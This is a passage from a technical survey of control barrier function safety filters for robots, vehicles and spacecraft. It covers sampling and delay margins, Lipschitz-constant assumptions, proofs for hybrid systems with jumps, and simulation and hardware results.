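A controller margin of 570 is also useless here. The simulation used α(h) = h for this bound, so the filter would let the robot, whose top speed is 5, approach only until h was about 570. The robot turned away from its target under the exponential margin and both Lipschitz margins, one with constants for the whole safe set and the other with constants for only the states reachable before the next check. It reached the target under the other two bounds.

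The physical margin of the Lipschitz bound shrinks in proportion to T, as does the direct margin in these figures. Checking ten times as often therefore lets the robot go ten times closer with either of these margins, and a hundred times closer with the second-derivative margin, which shrinks with T². The difference already mattered at T = 0.1, where the robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide with the second-derivative margin but stopped with every other margin.

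In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument without pointing it at the sun. It failed to reach the target direction with the exponential margin and with the whole-set versions of the Lipschitz and direct margins. It succeeded with the Lipschitz margin using local constants, which had to be recalculated at each check. Both simulations used exact dynamics, so they show how conservative the bounds are but not how well they tolerate model error.

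Some action must also be able to satisfy the margin. Breeden and colleagues show that such an action always exists if, everywhere in the safe set, some action can exceed the barrier condition by a fixed amount m, and if T is at most 2m divided by the largest η.

### Input delay

Delay has the same effect as a longer interval between checks. If an action takes effect n intervals after the measurement it was based on, the state may have moved for (n + 1)T seconds since that measurement by the time the next action replaces it. The Lipschitz argument still works with the longer time, but the margin becomes l₁(n + 1)TΔ. A delay of two intervals triples the margin, so the robot near the post would need a margin of 2.25 m/s instead of 0.75 m/s.

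If the delay is known, the filter can avoid most of this loss. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) describes a filter that stores the commands it has issued but the system has not yet carried out. The filter simulates those commands from the measured state to predict where the system will be when the new command takes effect, and applies the barrier condition there. The τv term in the car's stopping margin makes the same correction without simulation, by subtracting the distance the car will cover before the brakes engage.

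The prediction has to be accurate, because no new information can correct the system during the delay. Singletary and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the predicted state may be wrong by a bounded amount and the condition must hold for every state within that bound. They tested it on a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point, with noisy sensors. The ordinary filter kept the Segway within that distance at 40 checks per second but failed at 20, and it also failed when commands took effect 30 ms late. The version that allowed for sampling and sensor error kept the Segway within its limits.

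### Chattering

Running the filter faster doesn't always help. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that starts at states where b(x) is zero and the action has no immediate effect on h. The barrier condition doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones there, so the filter passes whatever the controller proposes. In continuous time this lasts an instant, but a digital filter holds the action for a full interval, which can carry the system to a state where the filter must correct sharply. Near such states b(x) is small, so the condition also permits very large actions. The filter may then switch rapidly between passing and overriding the controller's actions, which is called chattering.

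The first test simulated a linear model fitted to quadrotor data. The controller proposed a constant action of −0.1, and the filter checked it every millisecond. The filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

They then flew a 33 g quadrotor whose controller commanded slightly too little thrust to hover. The filter was supposed to stop it from sinking to the floor. In this system b(x) is zero whenever the vertical speed is zero, because thrust changes the speed at once but the height only later. With a check every 0.167 s, the filter's thrust commands jumped between 14 per cent below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it, and the quadrotor left its safe set.

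A larger margin would not fix this filter at the lowest point of the safe set. With h = 0 and the drone at rest, every action gives ḣ = 0, so no action can satisfy a condition that requires a positive ḣ. The theorems exclude this case. Bahati and colleagues require b(x) to stay away from zero on the boundary, and Breeden and colleagues require some action to exceed the barrier condition by m, which no action does at this point.

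Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies:

- The filter favours a known safe action more strongly as b(x) approaches zero. On the real drone, the chattering shrank to between 0.16 per cent below hovering thrust and 2 per cent above it, and the drone stayed in its safe set.
- The designer rotates the safe set so that b(x) is zero only where the original controller is already safe. This removed the chattering, but the designer has to verify the rotated set again.
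- The designer replaces the curved safe set with a smaller one whose boundary consists of straight sides, chosen so that b(x) is never zero. The drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

### Where the constants come from

With a known model, an engineer can calculate l₁, Δ and η from the equations, as Breeden and colleagues did. Without one, the engineer can measure the function at many points and compute the slope between each pair, |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖. The steepest of these slopes is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, which could be far larger. If measurements 0.1 apart all return the same value, the steepest measured slope is zero, but a spike of height 1 and width 0.02, with slopes of 100, could fit between two of them.

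*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point for noisy measurements. Unless the data cover every possible input, they support only a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound converges to the true value as data accumulate, and a less strict confidence level makes it overestimate the constant more often. Neither property guarantees an upper bound from a finite sample.

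Other methods calculate how many samples are needed for an estimate to be good with high probability. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the bound N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 700 samples are enough. With probability above 99.9 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of new samples from the same source would then contradict the estimate. A safety proof also needs the constant to hold in the remaining 1 per cent, where the bound doesn't limit how steep the function is, and for rare events or attacks, which needn't follow the distribution of the training data.

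The number of samples also rises steeply with the number of inputs. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimation gets harder as inputs are added, whatever the function is. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the number of samples grows as (1/δ)^(2d−1), where d is the number of inputs and δ is the permitted error in the estimate. With four inputs, halving the permitted error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many samples.

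Filters for unknown systems therefore assume an upper bound. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) presents a method that keeps a system safe from recorded transitions, without knowing its equations, but its first assumption is that the system's Lipschitz constants and top speeds are known. The method requires the slope of h to be continuous, but not Lipschitz. Its margin therefore includes twice the steepest slope of h times the current speed, to allow for a complete reversal of that slope within one interval. This term doesn't shrink with T, so checking more often can't remove it.

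Recent designs make similar assumptions. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a known reference model safe while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow it. The filter's margin becomes less restrictive as the real system gets closer to the model. The margin calculation uses two Lipschitz constants, one for h and one for ḣ, and the proof assumes that they exist. Liu and colleagues prove that their bound on the second derivative exists, using the fact that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum, but their proof doesn't provide the value an engineer needs for the filter.

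Bahati and colleagues' formula for a safe sampling time contains five constants, which they describe as "difficult to find in practice". One is the controller's Lipschitz constant. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives this constant for the output of a barrier-function filter when the system and its safety conditions are linear. It also replaces most of the filter's repeated optimisation with a direct formula, so checks can run more often.

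Bahati and colleagues propose running the filter without these constants by monitoring the barrier condition and recalculating the action just before the condition would fail. The proof still requires the constants to exist, to show that the recalculations can't become infinitely frequent, but their values need not be known. But the monitoring has to be continuous, and Mestres and colleagues note that computers can check such triggers only at discrete times.

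An assumed constant that is too large can stop the system from doing its job, as it did for the unicycle, while one that is too small invalidates the proof, and the error stays hidden until the system reaches a steeper region. For example, data from a car driven only on dry roads can't show how sharply friction changes at the edge of an ice patch. If the friction jumps there, the slope between two measurements on opposite sides of the edge grows without limit as they move closer together, so no finite constant is large enough.

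## Proofs: what survives kinks, mode switches and jumps

Suppose a system has one state variable, x, which must stay at or below zero, so h = −x. It moves according to ẋ = 2√|x|. At the edge of the safe set, where x = 0, the speed is zero, so h isn't falling and the barrier condition holds. But x(t) = t² is a valid motion from that point, because its speed, 2t, equals 2√(t²). After one second the system is at x = 1, outside the safe set.

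Staying at zero forever is also a valid solution, and so is waiting there for any length of time and then leaving. All these solutions exist because the slope of 2√|x| grows without limit near zero, so the function has no Lipschitz constant there. Nagumo's boundary test ensures only that at least one solution stays in the set, whereas a safety proof must show that all of them do. A system that starts inside the set, at x = −1, can also leave it. It follows x(t) = −(1 − t)², reaches zero after one second and can then continue out of the set.

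### Restoring the guarantee

The usual repair is to require Lipschitz motion. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proves that the barrier condition makes the safe set invariant if the motion, with the controller included, is locally Lipschitz, meaning that every state has a neighbourhood in which some Lipschitz constant holds. Only one motion can then follow from each starting state, so it is enough to show that one stays in the set.

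*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu et al., 2025) uses a condition that needs only continuous motion. The inequality ḣ ≥ −α(h) must hold in the safe set and in an open region around it, and α must be locally Lipschitz. Just outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. To leave the set, a system would have to cross this region with h falling, which the condition rules out. The condition correctly excludes the counterexample, because h falls at 0.2 per second at x = 0.01.

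The check outside the set is essential. If ẋ were 2√x for positive x and 0 elsewhere, h would not change over time while the system was in the safe set. The barrier condition would therefore hold there for any α, but the system could still leave from x = 0.

A sound filter, such as the car's, can also fail the check. Once the car's h is negative, full braking only holds it constant and no action makes it rise, so the car doesn't meet this version of the condition.

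### Filters that jump or blow up

The filter's output is part of the motion, so a filter can destroy the smoothness that its own proof relies on. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, with one barrier condition, no limit on the action, and a filter that applies the smallest action satisfying the condition. With a single control input, and with a and b as in the previous section, the action is

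u = 0 if a(x) + α(h(x)) > 0, and u = −(a(x) + α(h(x)))/b(x) otherwise.

If b is never zero and a, b and α(h) are locally Lipschitz, this action is locally Lipschitz too. But if b approaches zero while a + α(h) stays at −1, the action grows without limit. It is 10 when b = 0.1 and 1,000 when b = 0.001. Real actuators have limits, so when b is close enough to zero, no available action satisfies the condition.

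The output can also jump while staying small. Suppose a + α(h) is zero, so that the condition is bu ≥ 0, and the controller proposes u = 1. The filter passes this proposal where b is positive but returns u = 0, the closest permitted action, where b is negative, so its output jumps as b changes sign.

Ong and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every state in the safe set to have some action that satisfies the condition with room to spare. The example has no such action at b = 0. With this requirement, a slight change in the state changes the set of permitted actions only slightly, so the permitted action closest to the proposal changes continuously. If the filter enforces several conditions, a single action must satisfy them all with room to spare. The resulting filter is continuous but not necessarily Lipschitz, so the proof needs the check outside the set.

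A discontinuous filter can still be safe. In *Pointwise Optimal Feedback Laws for Hybrid Inclusions using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Montenegro, Sweatland and colleagues prove invariance for hybrid systems without requiring a continuous filter, but warn that arbitrarily small disturbances may then break the guarantee. They also give conditions under which the filter is continuous, both while the system moves smoothly and when it jumps. One of these conditions is again that some action satisfies every constraint with a margin.

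### Checking every slope at a kink

A robot in the corner of a room must keep x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, so h = min(−x, −y). At the corner, where x = y = 0, h has a kink, with gradient (−1, 0) on one side and (0, −1) on the other. A filter that uses only (−1, 0) checks that the robot isn't moving through the x wall but lets it move through the y wall.

The *Clarke derivative* replaces the missing slope at a kink with a set of slopes. The set contains the limits of the slopes at nearby points where h has a slope, as those points approach the kink, and every weighted average of those limits. For |x| at zero the limits are −1 and 1, so the Clarke derivative is the whole interval between them. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every slope in the set. Because the condition is linear in the slope, it holds for all the averages if it holds for the limits. The robot's filter therefore needs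 only two checks in the corner, ẋ ≤ 0 and ẏ ≤ 0.

These checks guarantee safety but can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the robot is instead outside the corner of a building, where it is safe if x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0, so h = max(x, y). From x = y = 0 it could safely increase x while decreasing y, but a filter that checks every slope blocks this because y falls. Ong and colleagues write such either-or constraints as matrix inequalities, which gives a continuous filter without shrinking the safe set.

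*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* uses the Clarke derivative in a predictive filter. A piecewise affine system follows a different linear law, plus a constant, in each region of states and actions. The paper assumes that the laws give the same result where regions meet, so the law of motion has kinks but no jumps. This covers a pendulum leaning on a springy wall, whose force builds up from zero, but not a tyre crossing onto ice, where braking drops at once from 6 to 1.5 m/s².

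The filter predicts where the fallback policy would take the system over a fixed horizon. It then limits how fast the present action may reduce the room left at each point of that path, and it applies a similar limit to a known barrier function at the end of the path. To relate the present action to a predicted state, it uses a matrix Q, which describes how that state shifts when the present state shifts slightly. If g measures the room left before the limits, the condition at each predicted state z is

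p Q f(x, u) ≥ −α(g(z)),

for every slope p in the Clarke derivative of g at z, and for every Q in the Clarke derivative of the predicted state.

Q has one value when the predicted path only crosses from one region to another. It can have several if the path runs along a boundary for a while, because each adjoining region then gives a different matrix. With three such stretches and two regions meeting at each, there can be 2³ = 8 matrices, and the filter must check them all.

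The amount of computation depends mainly on how the regions are defined. If they depend only on the state, the filter solves the same kind of optimisation problem as an ordinary barrier-function filter. If they also depend on the action, the solver has to determine which region the action falls in, using one yes-or-no variable per region. A standard predictive controller for such systems needs one per region for every planned step. In the paper's simulation of a four-room building, with nine regions and 40 steps, the filter needs 9 of these variables instead of 360.

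Solving the exact problem was still slow, so the paper adds an approximation that considers only actions on the line between the fallback action and the proposed one. It moves as far towards the proposed action as the conditions allow. This cut the average computing time by a factor of 10 to 100. Both versions kept the two heated rooms below their 26 °C limit, and the approximation was only slightly worse at holding the other two rooms near 20 °C.

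A second simulation tested the effect of ignoring a kink. A pendulum started at both its angle limit and its speed limit, while the controller pushed it to go faster. With a filter that used one randomly chosen slope, the pendulum exceeded the speed limit of 2 rad/s by up to 0.076 rad/s within the first 0.05 s. With the filter that checked every slope, it stayed within both limits. The size of the violation depends partly on the set-up, because the simulation applied the controller's torque when the single-slope filter found no permitted action.

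The paper's invariance theorem assumes that the filter's output is locally Lipschitz, and the opening counterexample shows why this assumption is needed. When the regions depend only on the state, the paper gives a condition that ensures the output is locally Lipschitz. When they also depend on the action, the output may jump, and the proof needs a stronger condition than the one the filter enforces.

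### Mode switches and jumps that the model includes

A hybrid model can represent the ice directly if the ice's location is known. The model has a list of modes, each with its own law of motion and a region of states where that law applies. The controller can choose some switches between modes, while others happen automatically when the state leaves a mode's region. A switch from mode i to mode j may also move the state instantly from x to R_ij(x), which is how the model represents an impact.

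Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend reachability to such models. They compute a value function V(x, i) for each mode i, with V ≥ 0 again marking the safe states. Inside the mode's region,

V(x, i) = min{ g(x), max[ V_stay, V(R_ij(x), j) for each available switch ] }.

Here g(x) is the current distance to failure, and V_stay is the value a moment later if the system stays in mode i, under the best action and the worst disturbance. Outside the region the system has to switch, so V(x, i) is the largest V(R_ik(x), k) among the available switches. If the environment rather than the controller picks the switch, V(x, i) is the smallest of these values.

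For the car, dry road and ice are two modes, and the ice begins 30 m before the obstacle. To stop in time, the car must reach the edge of the ice with the brakes already on and at no more than √(2 × 1.5 × 30) ≈ 9.5 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 15 m/s on the dry road takes 11.25 m, and the car covers another 7.5 m before the brakes engage. V therefore reaches zero 48.75 m from the obstacle, compared with 26.25 m if the whole road is dry. The computation needs no Lipschitz constant across the edge because it treats the two modes separately.

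The filter makes two decisions:

1. If the controller's proposed switch leads to a state with V ≥ 0, allow it. Otherwise, take the option with the highest V, which may be to stay in the present mode if that is possible.
2. After any switch, pass the controller's action if V > 0. If V = 0, apply the action that is best for safety.

To prove that V never falls below zero, suppose V(x, i) ≥ 0. By the formula, the best option has a value of at least V(x, i), and so at least zero. Whether the filter allows the proposed switch or replaces it, the system arrives at a state with V ≥ 0. Until the next switch, the ordinary reachability argument applies, since at V = 0 the best action keeps V from falling under any disturbance within its bound.

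This proof doesn't limit the size of a jump, because the filter only compares values before and after it. The filter needs advance information about where each switch can happen and where it leads, and it must identify the current mode correctly. It intervenes exactly at V = 0, so a digital version needs a margin to cover the time between samples.

### Simulations, robot tests and cost

Borquez and colleagues simulated a robot that can push against the ground while standing but has no control in the air, and gave it obstacles taller than its legs. One controller pushed it straight at the obstacles, and another made it hop too low to clear them. In both cases the filter intervened just before a collision became unavoidable and made the robot jump over the obstacle. With the first controller, the filter intervened earlier at the second obstacle because the robot was still coming down from its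 previous jump. Each decision took 0.16 ms on average, since the filter only looked up values computed in advance.

They also simulated a spacecraft whose thrusters fire for 60 s and are then unavailable for 300 s. The controller did nothing, and the filter fired the thrusters in time to avoid every obstacle from both starting points. In both simulations the model matched the simulated system, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't test its assumptions.

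Tests on a four-legged robot did strain those assumptions, but they used a planner that steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles, not the safety filter. The planner chose the robot's speed, direction and gait on a course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. Its value function allowed for disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s in the robot's velocity.

Simulations compared the planner with three predictive controllers, with 100 runs at each level of disturbance. The table gives the share of goal-reaching runs that avoided collisions.

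| Disturbance | Hybrid reachability | Predictive control | Predictive control with barrier function | Sampling-based predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% | 15% |

Borquez and colleagues attribute the planner's collisions at 0.4 m/s to model error, which added to the disturbance and could push the total past 0.5 m/s. These collisions were shallow, with an average peak depth of 4.8 cm on a grid with 10 cm spacing. In ten hardware trials, the robot finished the course without a collision under both walking controllers tested, even though people pushed and dragged it. This is encouraging, but a robot that collides in one run in four on average would still complete ten runs without a collision about 6 per cent of the time.

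The time needed to compute V grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as usual, and also with the square of the number of modes. For the robot's planner, which used four modes and four variables on a grid of 980,000 points, the computation took about seven hours. Doubling the number of modes would increase that to about 28 hours, while adding a fifth variable with 40 grid values instead would increase it to nearly 12 days. The obstacles also have to be known before the computation starts.

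Finding the exact set of states that can reach failure is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can do it for every such system. Borquez and colleagues' algorithm approximates V on a grid and may never finish for some systems. The invariance proof holds for the exact V, so an engineer has to allow separately for the error in the computed one.

### Barrier functions across jumps

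A barrier function avoids the grid, if an engineer can find one. Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, prove a theorem for systems that both move continuously and jump, including those whose states lie on curved spaces, such as the angle of a pendulum. In the sign convention used here, it has three conditions:

- While the system moves continuously, h must not fall at any state just outside the safe set.
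- If the system jumps from a state in the safe set, h must be at least zero after the jump, for every possible outcome.
- Every such jump must lead to a state that the model covers.

The first condition is weaker than Ong and colleagues' condition because it only requires that h not decrease outside the set. The car under full braking satisfies it. The opening counterexample still violates it, because h decreases as soon as x is positive. h may have kinks, and the theorem uses the worst slope in its Clarke derivative.

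A jump, like a step in discrete time, can take the state out of the safe set from deep inside it. The second condition therefore has to cover every safe state from which a jump is possible, while the first covers only states near the edge.

In Jirwankar and colleagues' example, a pendulum hits a wall, and its total energy must stay between two limits. The controller applies a force as the pendulum swings, and at each impact it chooses the fraction λ of the speed that the pendulum keeps. Suppose the pendulum has unit mass and reaches the wall at speed 2, the potential energy there is 1, and the lower limit on total energy is 1.5. The total energy after impact is then 1 + ½(2λ)² = 1 + 2λ², so the jump condition requires λ to be at least 0.5.

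### Zeno behaviour

The theorem guarantees that a motion stays safe for as long as the model can continue it, which may not be long. Suppose a ball leaves the ground at 5 m/s and keeps half its speed at each bounce. With gravity at 10 m/s², its flights last 1 s, 0.5 s, 0.25 s and so on. The ball bounces infinitely many times within 2 s, so the model cannot continue the motion past that time. This is an example of *Zeno behaviour*, in which infinitely many jumps occur in a finite time.

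A proof that the ball stays safe after every bounce is correct, but it doesn't cover what happens at 3 s. Jirwankar and colleagues give additional conditions under which motions are "complete", but their definition counts jumps as well as time, so the bouncing ball's motion is complete because its jumps never end. An engineer who needs safety at all later times must rule out Zeno behaviour separately.

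Filters that choose switches can cause the same problem by switching back and forth ever faster. Borquez and colleagues avoid this in their computation by allowing switches only at fixed time steps, which makes V less accurate. The spacecraft can't switch this way because its thrusters can't restart until 300 s after they stop.

### Jumps without warning

All these results require the model to include the jump. Now suppose that a jump can come at any moment and lower h by as much as J, and that the filter learns of it only afterwards. If h is the value just before the jump, the value just after it can be as low as h − J. This is at least zero only if

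h ≥ J

before the jump. Since the jump could come at any moment, the filter has to maintain this margin all the time. If h drops below J even briefly, a jump at that moment can take the system out of its safe set before any action has an effect.

One jump can use up the whole margin, so the set of states with h ≥ J is not invariant. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a jump from the edge of the new set can leave that set too. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on the number of jumps or a minimum time between them.

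Suppose jumps come at least s seconds apart, and the filter can raise h by at least r per second between them. If rs ≥ J, the filter rebuilds the full margin before the next jump, and a margin of J is enough for any number of jumps. If rs < J, each jump after the first costs a further J − rs, so surviving n jumps requires

h ≥ J + (n − 1)(J − rs)

at the start. If nothing rebuilds the margin, this is nJ. If the jumps never stop, no finite margin is enough.

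For example, the robot that must stay within 10 m of a post can walk at 5 m/s, and a sudden shove can move it 2 m. If shoves come at least 0.4 s apart, a margin of 2 m is enough. If they can come 0.1 s apart, the robot regains only 0.5 m between shoves, and it needs a margin of 5 m to withstand three. Even if it starts at the post, where h = 10, it can withstand only six.

J can also depend on the state. In the earlier collision, which took the car from 15 to 18 m/s, J is 9.75 m. At 5 m/s, the same 3 m/s increase would give a J of only 4.75 m. A filter can therefore reduce J for the next collision by slowing the car down, although braking doesn't rebuild the car's margin. If a second vehicle adds another 3 m/s after the car has braked to 12 m/s, h falls by a further 6.75 m. The car needs a margin of 16.5 m to survive both collisions.

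Checking more often shrinks the sampling margin but not J, because a jump is instantaneous. With checks every 0.01 s instead of every 0.1 s, the robot's total margin for a single shove falls from 2.0125 m to about 2.0001 m. More frequent checks also let the robot start walking back sooner. A warning helps more, because the robot can build up its margin before the shove. With 0.2 s of warning, it needs only 1 m of margin before the warning.

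J is an assumption, like a Lipschitz constant, and the largest recorded jump gives only a lower bound on it. J also has to be smaller than the largest value of h in the safe set. If a shove could move the robot more than 10 m, the robot would not be safe even at the post. No filter could then guarantee safety unless something else prevented the shove or gave warning of it.

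## Experiments: abrupt disturbances, learned models, sensor faults and attacks

Engineers can deliberately break one of a filter's assumptions in a simulation or a laboratory and count how often the system leaves its safe set. They might give the filter the wrong mass or a false sensor reading, or reverse the wind.

### A robot heavier than its model

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated a humanoid robot whose limbs and torso were 20 per cent heavier than its controller assumed. The controller commanded the hands to follow circles that would take them into the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso.

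The filter adjusts the joint speeds and assumes that the joints move exactly as commanded, but a heavier arm's joints don't. An ordinary barrier-function filter prevented about half of the collisions, and changing α didn't help. A filter that limited accelerations instead of speeds did no better.

The remedy was an extra margin in the barrier condition:

ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε,

where ∇h is the slope of h with respect to the joint angles and ε is a number the designer chooses. The filter stops h from falling any further once it reaches ‖∇h‖²/(αε), so smaller values of α and ε give a larger margin. For a joint limit, where ‖∇h‖ is 1, setting both to 10 stops the joint 0.01 rad, or about 0.6°, short of its limit.

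With ε = 10, the simulated robot had no collisions for any tested α up to 30. From 35 upwards, the commands jittered near the boundary and some collisions returned. Collisions also increased with ε, because the margin became too small for the model error. The theorem behind this condition guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged safe set, whose size depends on the largest disturbance. Designers tune these values by starting small and raising them until the robot performs well enough, so the resulting margin may not suit a different model error. The real robot weighed 102 kg, but its model assumed 96 kg. The filter kept both hands within the set distance of the shoulders while the robot balanced on one leg.

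The type of error can matter more than its magnitude. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the object a robot is carrying clear of a battery's two terminals. In simulation, the hazard rate was 26.9 per cent without the filter and 1.6 per cent with a filter that had the exact geometry. A 20 mm error in the terminals' positions, twice the filter's margin, raised the rate to 9.4 per cent, while a 10 mm error in the object's size raised it to 12.0 per cent, and the filter intervened less often. This is probably because the position errors were independent for the two terminals, whereas the size error changed every clearance by the same amount.

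### Sudden changes of wind, load and grip

A designer can tune a margin for a constant error, but in a mode switch the error changes while the system is running. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, describe a filter that carries a bank of models, each for a different combination of conditions such as wind, payload or friction. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. It uses each model to predict the latest measured state from the previous state and action.
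2. It adds up each model's squared errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps every model whose total is within a set tolerance of the best one.
4. It applies the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition under all the models it kept.

The filter relies on the best-fitting model alone when the tolerance is zero, and guards against every model in the bank when the tolerance is very large. Errors from before a change drop out of the total after W steps, so the filter needs neither the times of changes nor a method for detecting them.

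AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a quadrotor carrying an unknown payload through abrupt reversals of the wind. With their filter, the quadrotor stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting state, as it did with a filter that knew the true dynamics. The adaptive and robust filters used for comparison succeeded in 0 to 88 per cent of cases. In hardware tests, their filter also adapted to wind and the sudden release of a swinging load on a small quadrotor, and to varying tyre friction on a model race car.

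The safety theorem requires that, at every step, the filter has kept at least one model that is no more optimistic about h than the real dynamics. This is hardest to satisfy at the moment the dynamics change. When a car first touches ice, all W errors still come from the dry road, so the dry-road model fits best. The guarantee holds at that step only if the tolerance is large enough for the filter to have kept the ice model while the road was dry, in which case it was already allowing for ice. The theorem doesn't give a value for the tolerance, which AL-Sunni and colleagues chose by experiment. The theorem also assumes that some action satisfies the condition under every model kept, but a car that meets ice at 15 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, soon has no such action.

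Another approach is to make friction an input to the filter. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate a car's reachability value for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and for different track shapes. In simulations on 11 tracks outside the training data, the filter kept the car on the track throughout the tested friction range, provided it received the correct coefficient. They warn that a filter built for more grip than the road has can classify unrecoverable states as safe.

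They also tested the filter on a full-size car, with a professional driver deliberately approaching the boundaries. The car stayed between them in every session, at accelerations of up to about 0.99 g. The network's value is only an approximation, so this result is empirical. The filter also assumes friction stays constant over the 12 s horizon, so it doesn't allow for a patch of ice ahead.

The controller can also be faulty. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) reports tests in which a pilot shared control with an automated assistant that developed one of four faults. Without a filter, the faults made tracking errors 8 to 77 per cent larger than when the pilot flew alone. With the filter, the error stayed within 14 per cent of the pilot-only figure. In the worst fault, the assistant reacted 35 times too strongly, and the error was 77 per cent above the pilot-only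 figure without the filter but 13 per cent below it with the filter. However, the filter was active 67 to 100 per cent of the time in the fault scenarios, so it shaped most of the control itself.

### Disturbances with no known maximum size

Many robust filters need an upper limit on the size of the disturbance at any instant. If a robot may receive a hard but brief push, such a filter has to guard against a push that hard lasting forever. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead uses a limit on the disturbance's total effort. One measure of effort is size multiplied by duration, so a push of 30 m/s² for 0.1 s counts the same as a push of 3 m/s² for 1 s.

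For each state x, J(x) is the least disturbance effort that could make the system fail under the fallback policy. The designer chooses a budget D. The filter passes the controller's action while J is above D and switches to the fallback policy otherwise.

If J changes continuously and the system starts with J ≥ D, a disturbance with a total effort below D cannot cause a failure. J is zero at failure, so before any failure there is a last moment when J equals D. The fallback policy is in control from then on, so by the definition of J, the disturbance's total effort after that moment must be at least D.

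The same argument applies again whenever the system returns to a state with J ≥ D, just as the robot near the post can rebuild its margin between shoves. It doesn't cover a state jump, because J could then drop from above D to zero without passing through D.

So and colleagues compared this filter with reachability and barrier-function filters in three simulated tasks, running each comparison filter 200 times per setting. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, and an adversary could briefly push nearby agents towards it. Reachability filters that allowed for only small disturbances gave too little protection, while those that allowed for large ones kept the robot from making progress. The effort-based filter combined safety and task completion better than any of them. It also performed best when six robots had to swap places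 and responded to commands with a lag that was absent from training.

In the hardware test, a four-legged robot had to walk through four waypoints while a drone made random turns towards it. The effort-based filter again performed best, followed by the reachability filter that allowed for disturbances. The filter in these tests used a J that a neural network had learned, whereas the theorem requires the exact J.

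### Learned safety values that are too steep

For some tasks, nobody can write down a formula for h. One example is picking up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, using only camera images. But people can easily label an image as "spilled" or "not spilled", and from those labels a classifier can learn a function ℓ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. A second network then learns the reachability value V from ℓ.

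Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain why such a V works badly in a barrier-function filter. Suppose ℓ is 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failure. V is then 1 wherever the system can still avoid failure and −1 everywhere else. A barrier filter might require V after the next step to be at least 0.9 times its current value. Every action that leaves the system able to avoid failure passes this test, even one that takes it to the edge of the safe set. The filter therefore can't slow the approach to the edge, so it does nothing until the last moment and then makes a large correction.

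They prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)},

where L_V, L_ℓ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of V, ℓ and the dynamics. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the calculation gives to the future. For γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, V is at most about 1.8 times as steep as ℓ. This is an upper bound, so it proves that a smooth ℓ gives a smooth V, but not that a steep ℓ always gives a steep one.

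The bound also requires γL_f < 1. The pendulum discussed earlier has an L_f of at least 1.16, so γ would have to be below about 0.86, and V would give little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead.

Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the slope of ℓ towards a fixed value along straight lines between safe and failed examples. This penalty requires no extra labels. They also trained V on equal amounts of data from the fallback policy and from a policy that performs the task. Earlier methods used only the fallback policy's data, although the filter mostly evaluates the task policy's actions.

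The first experiment simulated a car that used camera images to steer past two round obstacles, with 100 runs for each filter. Without a filter, 41 per cent of runs were free of collisions. The slope penalty reduced the largest single-step change in ℓ from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The barrier filter's corrections were smaller than those of a filter that switches to the fallback policy, by 45 per cent with the penalty and 13 per cent without it. No runs with the penalty ended in a collision, compared with 3 per cent of runs without it.

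A robot arm then tried to lift the open bag, with 60 trials for each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but bag not lifted | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

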